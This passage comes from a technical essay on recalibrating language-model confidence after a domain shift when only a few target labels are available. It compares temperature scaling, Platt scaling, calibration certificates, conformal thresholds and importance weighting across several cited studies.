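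That AUROC is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier had only 24 source and 16 target questions, and the study did not use cross-fitting to test it on unseen questions. With thousands of possible words and only 40 texts, a classifier can separate almost any two samples, including two from the same domain. Arithmetic problems and Python exercises probably do have little overlap. For closer domains, though, a few hundred more prompts and a held-out test could show that the separation was an artefact of the small sample, and the weights might then be usable.

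### Labels for a guarantee

A guarantee takes many more labels than a useful correction. Afrin and Shihab turned their lower bound on calibration error into a certificate, a test that rejects a transferred map when labels from both domains prove that its error exceeds a tolerance. The proven error is

accuracy gap − shift in mean corrected score − mean error on the source − 4ε_s − 2ε_t

where each ε allows for sampling error in one domain. With n labels in the domain, six candidate calibrators and 95% confidence, ε = √(ln(560) / 2n). For 16 labels this is 0.44, so the two allowances add up to about 2.7. An accuracy gap can't exceed 1, and the certificate rejected nothing. With 1,024 labels in each domain the allowances still add up to 0.33. In simulations with a tolerance of 0.10, the certificate detected 13% of the maps that exceeded it. It can't approve a map at any sample size.

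Certifying an error limit takes fewer labels if the system may decline to answer. If a model makes no mistakes on n randomly drawn answers, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 10% only if 0.9ⁿ is at most 0.05, which requires 29 answers. With one mistake, it requires 46.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) used bounds of this kind to choose a confidence threshold for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. The aim was an error rate of at most 10% among the answered questions. With 25 target labels, no threshold qualified. The model could answer 28% of the questions with 50 labels, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500.

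A threshold set on MMLU-Pro alone let the model answer 29% of questions, with no guarantee for the new domain, and it let two other models answer none. Pooling labels from both domains helped when target labels were very scarce. But with 100 target labels, the pooled threshold let the model answer only 36% of questions, compared with 56% for a threshold set on the target labels alone, probably because the source labels dominated the pool.

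### Why 20 labels can also do harm

Li and colleagues got the opposite result with a similar number of labels. When they fitted a temperature on 20 target answers, ECE rose. The table compares the two studies.

| | Li and colleagues | Afrin and Shihab |
|---|---|---|
| Target labels | 20 | 16 |
| ECE before correction | 0.06–0.11 | 0.39 |
| ECE after fitting a temperature | 0.08–0.12 | 0.25 |
| Quantity minimised | ECE | Log loss |
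| Fitted parameters | 1 | 1 |

The initial miscalibration probably explains most of the difference. Suppose all answers have the same confidence and the model is right 80% of the time. Fitting a temperature then replaces the confidence with the observed accuracy, and the average error of that estimate is about 0.8 · √(0.16/n). With 20 labels this is about 7 percentage points, so fitting greatly reduces an initial error of 39 points but tends to increase one of 6 points. Fitting starts to reduce the average error at about 28 labels if the initial error is 6 points, and at about ten if it is 10 points.

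By this estimate, 20 labels should have slightly lowered LLaMA-65B's ECE in Li and colleagues' tests. Instead, it rose from 0.109 to 0.120. The fitting loss may be the cause, since they chose the temperature by its binned ECE on those 20 answers. Nobody has rerun the test with log loss, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Both studies fitted one parameter, so the number of parameters can't explain why they disagree, but it does affect how many labels other calibrators need. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, recalibrated Laya, a small model that outputs probabilities for a list of options. They divided 1,065 synthetic questions into four groups by question type and number of options, and used a separate recalibration map for each group. They then counted the labels needed to bring the average ECE below 65% of its original 0.143.

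| Calibrator | Labels per group |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 20 |
| Histogram binning (accuracy of each bin) | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 |

Platt scaling began to outperform temperature scaling at 40 labels per group. With up to 320 labels per group, its ECE was 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. These results are for new questions from the same pool, with labels from another language model. When Khan and Misri fitted the temperatures on six question sets and tested them on the seventh, the ECE fell only to 0.099, compared with 0.073 with random splits.

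Recalibration can also waste labels on a domain that needs no correction. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an external benchmark, replacing the old threshold with one chosen for the target raised accuracy from 14% to 87%. Where the base rate had not changed, using the same number of labels made accuracy slightly worse. A user may not know in advance which case applies.

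### A budget of 20 target labels

Suppose someone has 500 labelled source answers, 1,000 target prompts and enough money to grade 20 target answers. The best starting point is a temperature fitted to the 500 source labels by minimizing log loss. At a confidence of 0.8, the sampling error in the recalibrated confidence is 1.8 percentage points, so nearly all of the error in the target domain will come from the shift between domains.

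The next step is to use the target prompts, which are already available. A domain classifier trained on half of the source questions and half of the prompts, then tested on the rest, shows whether weighting is possible. If its held-out AUROC is close to 1, the weights are useless. In the two-topic example, the weights are usable and give the 500 labels an effective sample size of about 214. The weighted accuracy of 60% then has a standard error of about 3 points, compared with 11 points for an estimate from 20 target labels alone. However, the weighted estimate is right only under covariate shift.

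The 20 labels can check that assumption. They should come from a random draw of the 1,000 prompts and be graded by the rule that will apply in use. If the unweighted fit puts accuracy at 80% and the weighted fit puts it at 60%, the likelihoods favour the unweighted fit when at least 15 of the 20 answers are right. This threshold picks the correct fit 80% of the time if the true accuracy is 80%, and 87% of the time if it is 60%. A result far below both estimates, such as six right answers, would point to conditional shift.

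Without usable weights, a sensible approach is to fit one temperature on the source and target labels, with the source labels scaled down. The right scale depends on τ, the source map's typical error in a new domain. At an accuracy of 80%, the source labels should together count as 0.16/τ² answers. The table shows the result in the simple case where all answers have the same confidence.

| Typical error of the source map | Total weight of the 500 source labels | Share of the 20 target labels in the fit | Typical error of the combined fit |
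|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 64 answers | 24% | 4.4 points |
| 10 points | 16 answers | 56% | 6.7 points |
| 30 points | 1.8 answers | 92% | 8.6 points |

If the source labels span several domains, leaving out each domain in turn gives an estimate of τ. Otherwise one has to guess it. About 10 points seems reasonable for a new subject in the same kind of exam, and about 30 for a new kind of task, because Afrin and Shihab's source temperatures had an average ECE of 0.28 on other tasks. The weighting follows from standard statistics, but neither Afrin and Shihab nor Li and colleagues tested it. Platt scaling is a poor choice at this budget unless the raw scores are known to be wrong in a way a temperature can't correct.

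The same 20 answers also give a conformal threshold for 90% coverage, which is the nineteenth-smallest of their nonconformity scores. These should be the raw scores, so that the fitted temperature doesn't affect the threshold. Over random draws of the 20 answers, coverage then averages 90.5% with a standard deviation of about 6 points, regardless of the kind of shift between the domains. To show that the model's error rate is below 10%, the user would have to grade at least nine more answers and find all 29 correct.
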